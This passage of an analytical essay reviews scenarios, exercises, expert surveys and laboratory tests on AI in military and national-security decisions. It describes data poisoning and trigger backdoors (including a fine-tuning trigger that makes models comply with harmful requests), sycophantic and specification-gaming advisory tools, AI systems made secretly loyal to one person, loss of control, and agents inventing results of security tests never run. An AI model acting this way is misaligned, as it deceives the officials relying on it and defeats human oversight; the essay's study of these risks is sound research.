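That step has a real parallel. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now cited an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model had confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list, but someone caught the mistake. Khlaaf also put the baseline accuracy of military AI at 30 to 60%, but she didn't say which systems or tasks the figure covers, so it can't be used as the error rate missing from the story.

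Antipov reports that Airwars, citing a recent book on American military AI, said that in some operations people took a direct part in only two of six stages and partly supervised one other, while the remaining three ran automatically. The Russian headline says that AI already runs four of the six stages, a total that includes the partly supervised one.

Airwars proposes scrutinizing the whole chain instead of one drone or one program. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher and co-author, objects to the reassuring phrase "human in the loop" because an operator can be present without being able to check the output or intervene. The story also suggests narrower fixes, such as requiring a human translator to check a phrase before it alone can set off an army's emergency protocol, or no longer treating a score of seven as different in kind from a score of six.

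Rosen and Anderson-Samways present a case about concealed vehicles in which nothing goes wrong. They use it to persuade policymakers to extend the Pentagon's rules to tools that only advise. They list failures separately, so readers have to connect them to the case themselves.

Some of those failures would fit this scenario easily. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the analyst plainly wants to strike before the vehicles leave, the tool might understate the harm to civilians. Another is specification gaming, in which a model learns to satisfy a slightly wrong objective. A tool rewarded for confirmed targets could rank minor targets that are easy to confirm above important ones that are harder to confirm. In either case, the tool's output would look normal to everyone involved.

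Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, a legal review of the tools themselves, and readable records of how a model reached its recommendation. They also want purchasing standards, better training, and money for testing and security. Their most demanding proposal is careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. The labour is manageable even at the reported pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day. Fifteen minutes at each of six stages would take 510 hours of work a day, or about 64 people on eight-hour shifts. The delay is the harder problem, since the vehicles may move before the hour and a half of review is over.

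Alejandro Ortega's *A Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems* (2025) calls for a law that would require AI companies to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model and to report incidents to a government agency, which would then help them change their safety procedures. The proposal borrows from rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. The paper ends with a hypothetical cyber incident in which every part of this process works.

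A story like this helps a legislator see who would do what and in what order. It is weak evidence that the law would work, because the same author designed both the incident and the response. A harder case involving decision-support tools would be a bad summary on a classified network, where the ministry sees the failure but the company that built the model never learns of it.

### Poisoned sources and rival tools

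The stories so far do not require an enemy to interfere with the software. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum that Israel's Institute for National Security Studies published in April 2026, treats such interference as an instrument of statecraft. It begins by comparing data poisoning with hacking and propaganda. A hacker usually has to break into a protected system, and a propagandist has to get people to read the propaganda, but a state that poisons data may need to do neither. It can leave false material where developers or search tools are likely to collect it, and the official who is eventually misled may never see the original.

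Hershkovitz pictures the route as a three-storey building, with data on the ground floor, algorithms above it, and applications at the top, where people use the results. The memorandum is meant to give engineers and security officials a common vocabulary, so it relies on real cases more than invented ones:

- In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations.
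- Manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a public collection of captioned images, showed in 2023 how small changes could enter the data behind large models.
- The Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia.
- In a 2018 research study, small changes to medical data misdirected a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

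None of these cases involved an intelligence or military tool. Even for the Pravda network, Hershkovitz writes only that models may later absorb the material or search tools may bring it up. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can tamper with the material AI models draw on, but they don't show that a state has done this to change what a minister reads. The memorandum's statement that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" is therefore better supported for public models than for government ones.

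Hershkovitz makes two points that many scenarios miss. First, people and models increasingly learn from the same sources, so an analyst who checks a summary against Wikipedia may be no more independent than the council's reviewer who asked the same tool. Second, poison can lie dormant, as in a sleeper agent, so a state can put it in place well before the crisis it is meant for.

The proposed remedies start with records of where data came from, kept from the moment someone builds a dataset or model. Agencies should also hold exercises to see how analysts behave when outputs are plausible but unreliable. They should assume that some poisoning will succeed and decide in advance how to work when they can't trust a tool.

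In fiction about nuclear crises, both sides have a decision-support tool. In a story set in the Taiwan Strait in 2028, an American system warns that a Chinese missile strike is probable within days. Officers point out that the activity might be an exercise, but the admiral doesn't want to be responsible for another Pearl Harbor and raises the alert level. A Chinese system classifies the alert as preparation for an American strike, China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American system's estimate of the likelihood of a Chinese strike rises. A companion story set a year later describes a similar escalation between India and Pakistan after a bombing in Kashmir. The stories are meant to show how a tool for exploring possible futures can turn into one that appears to predict a single future.

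The error in reasoning is implicit in the stories, but a numerical example makes it clear. Suppose the American tool estimates an 80% chance of an attack, or odds of 4 to 1, and then detects missile units dispersing. If a country planning to attack would disperse them 90% of the time, and a country with no such plan 20% of the time, the new evidence multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising them to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

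But the Americans have just raised their own alert level. A frightened country with no plan to attack might now disperse its missiles 85% of the time to protect them. The evidence then multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the estimate should rise from 80% to 81%. A tool that ignores what its own side has done will mistake the other side's reaction for proof. (All these figures are invented.)

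The proposed remedies include checklists and deliberate pauses like those that pilots and doctors use, training to recognise the biases that lead people to accept confident outputs, and war games that combine people and AI. Language models, including ChatGPT, helped to draft the stories, partly to show how such models describe a crisis. If such models tend to escalate the conflicts they write about, the escalation in both stories is weaker evidence of how officials would behave.

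### Leaders and hidden loyalties

In all of these cases, the people who use the tool want to serve their institution, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, is about people who want to take it over. They warn that a leader who today needs thousands of people to cooperate might one day need only software. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking, which they describe as far beyond the systems of April 2025.

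In one short scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, and demands that they put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead, and the courts permit it under pressure. In a military scenario, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

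The same ambiguity that affects robots could affect a decision-support tool. An official might ask a model for legal grounds to postpone an election, and its developers have to decide whether it should list them, refuse, or list them with the strongest objections. Davidson and colleagues add that a model may lack the context to judge whether an action is illegal, and that its users can give it false information about recent events.

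Davidson and colleagues also describe how AI advice could help someone already planning a coup. A leader with exclusive access to the best models could ask for propaganda, political strategy and weak points in constitutional safeguards, and find out which other AI systems would go along. This is misuse by an authorised user, as when the deputy adviser rewords a request until a tool produces the wanted draft. But the deputy still needs an analyst's signature, whereas the president in the scenario has replaced the analysts. As an example of the check that would disappear, Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior American officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss a prosecutor.

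Hidden loyalties could do damage even if every official were honest. In this scenario, the head of an AI company tells the firm's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until governments and armies deploy the resulting models. Such a model would pursue that person's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had foreseen, unlike a sleeper agent that waits for one trigger. A briefing tool with this loyalty could favour one faction through its choice of emphasis, without including any false sentences for a reviewer to find.

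In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, but they expected the automation of AI research to make it much easier. They recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties, security that protects against a company's own executives, buying from several providers, and rules that stop models from helping with coups. They also suggest writing some of those rules into government contracts.

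Their proposals may conflict with Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement where a company's limits are stricter than the law. In the story about the president, the courts approve the deployment, so a rule that barred only illegal uses would not have stopped it.

### The imaginable and the probable

Names, times and percentages make all these stories easier to follow. In a Brookings Institution paper, *The Rise of the Futurists*, the political scientists Montgomery and Nelson (2020) argue that these details also make the stories more convincing than they should be. When planners can't estimate how likely a danger is, they often ask how bad it would be instead. Montgomery and Nelson see value in that switch but argue that people still judge likelihood, and do it badly.

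One reason is the conjunction fallacy. For any events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

because B cannot happen along with A unless A happens. It must therefore be at least as likely that software wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter as that it does so after mistranslating a text sent from a community centre. Yet the longer version is easier to picture, and people tend to rate a detailed sequence as more likely when it fits their view of the world. An analyst who splits a path into many estimated steps can make a danger look too remote, while a novelist who narrates the same steps can make it look imminent.

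People who feel dread tend to neglect probability and to equate being vulnerable with being at risk. A single commissioned scenario can also become an anchor that keeps later estimates too close to it.

Montgomery and Nelson, citing the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, report that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to begin. Planning for surprise encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. They also blame the American "one percent doctrine", under which officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, for excessive vigilance about Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel whose premise was biologically implausible.

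The Clinton example can also be used to defend scenarios, because better defences against disease may have been worth buying even though the novel was wrong. The standard reply to the objection is roughly that a scenario tests whether an institution is prepared, as a fire drill does, rather than predicting what will happen. Montgomery and Nelson accept a version of this argument, praising Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, for revealing problems such as hospitals' lack of spare capacity.

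The reply has limits. A fire drill takes only ten minutes, but keeping missiles ready to launch changes the danger it is meant to guard against. A government also can't prepare for everything, so someone has to judge, at least roughly, how likely each scenario is. The reply is strongest when the remedy is cheap or useful in many situations, or when the scenario points to a weakness that someone can check for today. For example, an army can check whether its night shift has a translator without knowing the odds of a mistake like the one about Christo.

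Montgomery and Nelson also offer rules for writing better scenarios. Writers should change the present as little as possible, avoid heroic assumptions about technology or organisations, consult experts, and include commonplace dangers as well as exotic ones. These rules are sensible, but the one about heroic assumptions has become dated. In 2020 Montgomery and Nelson expected slow procurement and testing to hold back American military AI. Since then, more than half the Pentagon's workforce tried commercial chatbots within a year of their introduction, and a 2020 scenario that predicted this would probably have broken the rule.

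### Which scenarios earn the defence

Most of this defence applies to the Airwars story. Its components resemble tools already in use, and an army could check for the absent translator, the three-minute limit and the sharp cut-off at seven, then fix them fairly cheaply. The defence does not cover the claim by Airwars that human oversight is "steadily disappearing", because an invented strike cannot support a claim about a trend. The story also does little to help an army decide which of the six stages to fix first, since something can go wrong at all of them.

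Because the targeting scenario by Rosen and Anderson-Samways contains no disaster, readers have none to mistake for a forecast, but the scenario also tests nothing. It is an illustration, and the support for their recommendations comes from the list of failures. Ortega's incident tests a proposed law only under conditions that suit that law.

Hershkovitz's remedies are easier to accept than the account of the threat. Records of where data came from would help trace honest mistakes as well as enemy forgeries, so an agency could justify them without knowing how often states poison data. But public cases involving chatbots and Wikipedia are a poor basis for estimating how much to spend on detecting poisoned data that lies dormant.

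The defence only partly justifies the nuclear stories. A warning tool should allow for its own side's moves whether or not a crisis is likely, and an exercise could test whether it does. But in both stories every cautious officer loses the argument, with a countdown clock on the wall, and Montgomery and Nelson distrust this kind of drama. Officials who thought this outcome likely might try to make their own warning systems faster, and so repeat the mistake of planning mainly for a surprise attack.

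*AI-Enabled Coups* is the hardest to judge, because its scenarios are frightening, depend on very capable AI, and have no good record to compare against. Several of its remedies would be useful even if a coup is unlikely. Buying from more than one provider limits the damage from an ordinary defect, and security controls that apply to executives also make theft by other insiders harder. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access. That would give more people the chance to steal or misuse those capabilities. Whether sharing is worth that risk depends on how likely a coup is, which the scenarios cannot establish.

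## Exercises with officials and ratings by experts

In a table-top exercise, officials play the decision-makers in a fictional crisis and talk through what they would do. Unlike characters in a published scenario, they can refuse to do what the plot needs, and they sometimes surprise the people who wrote it. This partly meets the complaint that vivid fiction persuades more than it should, because the organisers learn something from the officials' reactions. But the way the crisis is written and the choice of participants still affect the result.

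Of three exercises with detailed public records, only the one on nuclear command deals directly with decision-support tools. The other two, a cyber crisis exercise held in Europe and a Canadian workshop on the future of AI, mainly show how such exercises work.

### A cyber crisis in three countries

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research institute RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members. The background material came from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI.

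The crisis has two turns. In the first, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. The cabinet can still put pressure on the company, however. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model that has few safety restrictions and that anyone can download and run. The cabinet then loses its leverage, because no order to a company can change the copies that criminals already have.

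The players debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, which took time they might have spent responding. They had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. They also had no baseline review of how exposed power grids, hospitals and similar systems were to such attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Some proposed restricting access to the model, while others simulated attacks on critical systems to find the weak points. They disagreed over whether to share threat intelligence with a few trusted allies or much more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

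Shamir and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, review their cyber defences, and build their own capacity to test models. They also recommend using public funding and purchasing as leverage to get information from developers. In a crisis, governments should send specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk, which participants found more useful than a general warning. Shamir and colleagues also want international arrangements that can start working quickly.

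The officials in the exercise were managing a model that other people misused, not a tool that advises the cabinet, and they had no reason to doubt their own briefing papers. Some of the lessons still apply to advisory tools. A ministry that suspects its summarising tool of inventing sources also needs a rule for when to withdraw it and a way to test it without relying on the vendor's claims. A variant of the exercise could put false claims from a faulty tool into the players' own briefings and record who noticed.

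### Four futures for nuclear command

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a one-day workshop in Washington on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the system of sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give orders to nuclear forces. About 60 people attended. According to the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), they included the Pentagon and Air Force officials in charge of these systems, a former head of US Strategic Command, a former State Department arms-control chief, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. The foundation Longview Philanthropy paid for the workshop.

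The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes four future worlds based on two uncertainties: how far states will build AI into nuclear command, and what international rules will govern it.

| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, including decision support | Most nuclear states back a joint declaration | Stable |
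| AI Arms Race | Widespread, including targeting | None | Dangerous |
| Human Controlled Stability | Only support work such as logistics | Shared restraint, hard to verify | Fairly stable |
| Asymmetric Instability | The US and China cautious; Russia, Pakistan and North Korea not | None that anyone can enforce | Volatile |

Groups discussed what each scenario would mean for strategic warning (detecting an attack), adaptive targeting (revising target lists as intelligence arrives) and decision support. In the AI Stability Zone, tools help commanders work through large streams of data and refine their options, but are not allowed to change or recommend nuclear target lists on their own. In the AI Arms Race, software updates these lists in real time with only nominal human oversight.

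In Human Controlled Stability, states have promised to keep decisions and high-level intelligence under human control, but some observers suspect that AI is now used to filter intelligence. This matters for decision support because a government could keep its promise about launch decisions and still use software to select what the president reads beforehand.

The question sheet had 18 items. Participants first summed up their world in a sentence and listed eight to ten events that would have to happen by 2030 to bring it about. Later items covered how command would change, whether people could keep control of escalation, and the risk of false alarms or too much reliance on AI-generated intelligence. No matching item covered missed attacks, although a warning tool can also fail by missing one.

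Eight months later, the Institute for Security and Technology published three conclusions in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The first is that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. The second is that officials, officers and engineers need war games designed to stress-test decision-support tools. The third is that no existing framework credibly covers how to certify and verify military AI, let alone AI in nuclear systems. Longview Philanthropy then funded an executive committee and four working groups to continue the project.

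The conclusion about human control is hard to count as a finding, because the organisers wrote it into the four worlds. Only the two worlds with shared restraint are stable, and in three of the four, AI errors have caused near misses before the discussion begins. An official who left convinced that AI errors could start a nuclear crisis may have been accepting an assumption that the organisers had presented several times that day.

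The claim about certification is better supported, because it concerns the present and people who run nuclear command systems were in the room and could have objected. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, also reported from its wider work on the subject that procurement can't keep up with innovation, and that the people who operate nuclear command systems distrust both the new tools and the data behind them. He nevertheless expects AI to gradually enter warning, planning and the drafting of courses of action. If he is right about both the distrust and the spread of AI, the operators' distrust may delay the tools but not keep them out.

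### How the Canadian workshop chose its futures

Two weeks earlier, on 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives had met in Ottawa under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, had organised the meeting. Participants received the scenarios in a background paper, spent the day discussing them and could comment on a draft of the report.

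Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, are unusually open about how they chose the futures. They combined five rates of progress in AI, two levels of controllability, and three answers to the question of how many developers lead the field. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they took five:

- *AI Stall*, in which AI in 2030 is much like that of 2025;
- *Precarious Precipice*, with advanced and mostly controllable AI that still falls short of humans at some tasks;
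- *Hypercompetition*, with two or more controllable superintelligences, meaning systems that far exceed people at most or all mental work;
- *Hyperpower*, with only one;
- *Rogue ASI*, with at least one superintelligence that nobody can control.

Superintelligence appears in six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five that participants discussed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme cases because these are harder to handle and governments neglect them. They think human control of a superintelligent system is highly unlikely, but kept the two combinations that assume it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. These are sensible reasons for choosing what to discuss, but they mean that the share of alarming futures on the list does not indicate how likely such futures are.

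The main recommendation was that governments should start preparing for AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas to arrive within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that ignoring this possibility would be irresponsible even if the chance were only 5%. They may well be right, but their argument rests on the size of the stakes and on outside evidence about the pace of AI, so the discussion in Ottawa could not have confirmed or refuted it. Participants also suggested limits on models that could help attackers cause mass harm, arms-control agreements among the AI powers, and checks to stop one leader or company from controlling powerful systems.

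The report mentions decision support only in passing, under what it calls gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes governments to automate one decision after another until people hardly affect the outcome. One proposed remedy is to cap the share of tasks that an institution may automate in sensitive areas. In a targeting chain, a rule that a human must make the final decision would allow an army to automate every step before it, while a cap on automated tasks might not.

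### Separating the script from the result

A rough way to separate an exercise's findings from its script is to ask whether the players could have done otherwise. In the European sessions they could not avoid the national champion or the open-weight rival, because the organisers had written both into the story. But nothing in the published summary suggests that the script stopped officials from producing an agreed definition of a national AI crisis. They argued about the definition instead, which is evidence about their institutions, and a ministry can check whether it has one. The complaint that no one could evaluate FlowGPT independently is harder to classify, since nobody can test an invented model.

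Exercises are good at exposing gaps such as two departments each expecting the other to act, a fact that everyone needs but only a company has, or an hour lost deciding whom to call. They reveal little about what the software can do, because the organisers decide that FlowGPT is capable of large-scale attacks and the players work from that assumption.

Some organisers explicitly ask participants to accept the premise, as the Institute for Security and Technology did when it asked its participants not to "fight the scenario". This saves time, because experts can easily spend a whole morning debating whether North Korea would act as the scenario describes. But it may also discourage engineers from objecting that a tool could not work as described, and such objections are about the only evidence on technical feasibility that the meeting could produce. Organisers could collect objections in writing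 beforehand and publish them with the results.

The number of participants can also be misleading. The European exercises involved 45 to 60 people but only three group discussions. Even if all three groups got stuck on the definition of a crisis, most governments might not have that problem. If only 37% of such groups would get stuck, all three would still do so about one time in twenty.

American researchers have repeated their scenarios more often. RAND simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, which has to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights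 from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. If all ten groups had run into the same difficulty, the 37% in the earlier calculation would rise to about 74%. Repeating a scenario reduces the influence of any one outspoken participant, but not the influence of the story, which is the same in every run.

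To test whether a detail of a scenario matters, organisers have to vary it between groups. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, did this in early 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience received different information about how far a rival power had integrated AI. The differences had no observable effect on strategy. A small trial can miss a modest effect, but the result is still a reason to doubt scenarios in which the rival's AI drives the whole crisis.

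The same design would suit decision support. Half the groups could receive a summary that marks every claim that rests on only one source, and the other half could receive the same summary without the marks. The organisers would then count how many groups in each half asked for the original document before they moved any troops.

The choice of participants shapes an exercise as much as the scenario does. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that the Army brought 14 senior executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The stated aim was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. According to a Breaking Defense article that appears to describe the same event, each executive suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict and then took questions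 from officers and officials. The session produced no definitive answers.

Executives who sell a product are unlikely to advise an army to buy less of it, but they may know more than anyone else about what it can do. Officials have included them in such exercises since at least June 2024. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that participants in a simulated attack on an AI system that month said such an attack would need a different playbook. Organizers can offset the executives' bias by also inviting likely critics, such as testers who rejected an earlier version or a unit that stopped using the tool.

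Seniority also matters because people who play cabinet members will notice the problems that cabinets have. No minister would have seen the absent translator or the three-minute limit in the Airwars story. An exercise about decision-support tools therefore needs night-shift analysts at least as much as ministers.

### Five threats rated in Australia

Exercises of this kind do not show how likely a threat is. Officials who have to decide which threats to prioritise want probabilities, so some organisations have asked experts to estimate them.

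In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law to rate five threats. They judged how likely each threat was and, separately, how bad it would be, using the method of the UK's national risk assessment. *Horizon 2* (2025), the charity's submission to an Australian government consultation, gives the results. "Likely" means at least a 55% chance of moderate or worse harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm starts at about nine deaths or 20 million Australian dollars, "high impact" starts at 41 deaths or 200 million dollars, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or 20 billion dollars.

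| Threat | Government measures inadequate | Likely within five years | High impact if it happens | Of which catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not given |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

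Of the threats the experts rated, unreliable agent actions are the closest to decision support. This category covers AI agents that try to do what the user wants and fail, for example by making up the results of a security test they never ran. The failure needs no attacker, and more experts expected it to cause serious harm than any other threat. They were much less likely to call it catastrophic than loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer. The experts were considering the whole economy, so the 71% figure can't serve as an estimate for intelligence summaries or target lists.

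Small differences in the table, such as 47% versus 52%, mean little. Even in a random sample of 64 experts, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI Act, and it helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, which announced the ratings in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) while the government was divided over regulation. The sample was not random, and experts who agree to rate AI threats for a campaign probably worry about them more than colleagues who don't respond.

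*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), a Strategist article about the study, puts the chance of harm from access to dangerous capabilities at 40 to 50% and the harm, if it happens, at 201 to 1,000 deaths a year. The midpoint of the first range, 45%, is the chance of roughly nine or more deaths, not of several hundred. An expert who thought that half of such events would kill more than 200 people would put the chance of a toll above 200 at about 22%.

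The article also compares loss of control, which the experts thought 10 to 20% likely, to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The two may well belong in the same square of a risk chart, but there is no record of past loss of control on this scale to base estimates on, as there is for pandemics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be.

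The column on government measures deserves more trust than the forecasts because it doesn't require prediction. Lawyers and former officials can know whether an agency has the power to inspect or withdraw a model, and readers can check their answers against the law.

### What American practitioners fear

The Institute for Security and Technology ran a larger survey in 2026, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July. Of these respondents, 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years. Each respondent was offered $150, and 16 answered in an interview.

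When asked for the three gravest threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Weak cybersecurity in AI systems and people gradually ceding control to those systems tied at 39%. On military matters, respondents ranked decision cycles that outpace human command as the top risk. They also named decision support as one of the largest military opportunities, and 73% thought that intelligence analysis and early warning were among the functions with the most to gain from AI. These views are compatible because speed can make a tool both useful and dangerous.

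Several results directly concern planted or invented intelligence. In information warfare, respondents worried most about influence campaigns that AI runs and adapts faster than anyone can counter. Next came AI-generated intelligence products that sway policy in a crisis, along with a loss of confidence in intercepted signals and satellite images. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, reports the results of further questions for respondents with nuclear expertise. Half of them found AI in nuclear command concerning, and 21% viewed it positively. For the biggest risks, they chose wrong or ambiguous warnings (62%), automation bias under time pressure (62%), and limited transparency (52%). The nuclear questions were optional, and fewer than 111 people answered them.

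This result agrees with what the nuclear workshop concluded a year earlier. Some of the agreement may come from the list of options, though, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on the findings of table-top exercises when they wrote the survey questions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They recruited through professional networks and then through participants' suggestions, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take AI risk seriously. All respondents were based in the United States, and all saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner say that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction, but even a much larger sample from the same networks would lean the same way.

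The forecasts need the most care. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was almost no agreement. In the web summary, this became a claim that 33% "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which is a share of respondents rather than a median probability. Another headline figure is that 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This covers only respondents who answered both questions, and it includes, for example, someone who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept 2%.

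Surveys are also hard to compare. The Australians rated the chance of a harmful event in their own country, while the Americans rated the chance of losing control, whether or not anyone came to harm. Their estimates are therefore not directly comparable, even though the American figure of 33% over ten years would mean about 18% over five if the chance stayed the same every year, which is within the Australian range of 10 to 20%. The surveys also define "catastrophe" differently, as more than 1,000 deaths in the Australian survey and at least 10 million in the American one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collects the ratings of 272 international experts, would class a disaster with 5,000 deaths as only "severe".

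That last study presents its figures as a summary of expert opinion, not as calibrated frequencies. The same caution applies to the Australian and American numbers. The respondents' opinions may still be a reasonable guide to where to look first. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts placed national security among the three most vulnerable sectors, with information and finance.

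The American respondents agreed most strongly on what AI must never do. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not control nuclear command on its own. Majorities also supported bans on autonomous military action (70%), autonomous cyber operations (67%), autonomous escalation (65%), lethal force without human authorisation (56%) and AI in mass surveillance (52%).

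Nearly all these limits apply to machines that act. A decision-support tool could rank targets, draft options and give a false warning without crossing any of them, except perhaps the ban on mass surveillance, which had the least support. The limits also would not prevent automation bias, one of the nuclear respondents' main worries.

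## Laboratory tests of the models

Exercises start from the premise that an attack on a tool has worked or that a model has given bad advice. Laboratory tests can check whether these things happen. Researchers have poisoned models, hijacked them with hidden instructions and put them in charge of fictional countries in simulated crises, so the basic technical steps in the scenarios are possible. How easily a real adversary could repeat them depends largely on how much access the researchers assumed.

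Researchers have often assumed that attackers have more knowledge of a model, and more access to it, than is realistic. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, written for the British government by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast, reviewed 415 documents from 2013 to 2023. In about 60% of the academic papers on attacks, the attacker knew everything about the model, including its internal parameters. In 25%, the attacker could easily interfere with its training. Most of the papers dealt with image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate. The reviewers found no tests of defences in live use and only a handful that used realistic testbeds or simulators.

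Part of this criticism is out of date. It is now plausible for an attacker to have full knowledge of a model, since anyone can download an open-weight one, and strangers can contribute to the training of a model that learns from the public web. The review's coverage also ends before most of the experiments on language models. But the criticism is still worth raising about each new result.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that reports of penetration tests (trial attacks on one's own systems) should state the attacker's capability and the interface they used, as well as the success rate. Testers have usually counted a break-in, such as a stolen password or control of a server, as success, but an attacker can make an AI tool fail without one. A 5% success rate is more serious if the attacker only had to publish a web page than if they needed to be able to edit a ministry's archive. Their proposal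 is an argument about method rather than an experimental result, but it is a good checklist for reading the experiments.

### Poisoned training data

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a model's initial training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

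In this experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to poison the largest models, which learned from about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, for instance 0.1%, which here would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. A larger training set therefore doesn't dilute the poison as expected, and it gives an attacker more places to plant such documents.

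In fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Here the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack. Without the trigger the models behaved normally, so an ordinary acceptance test could easily miss the problem.

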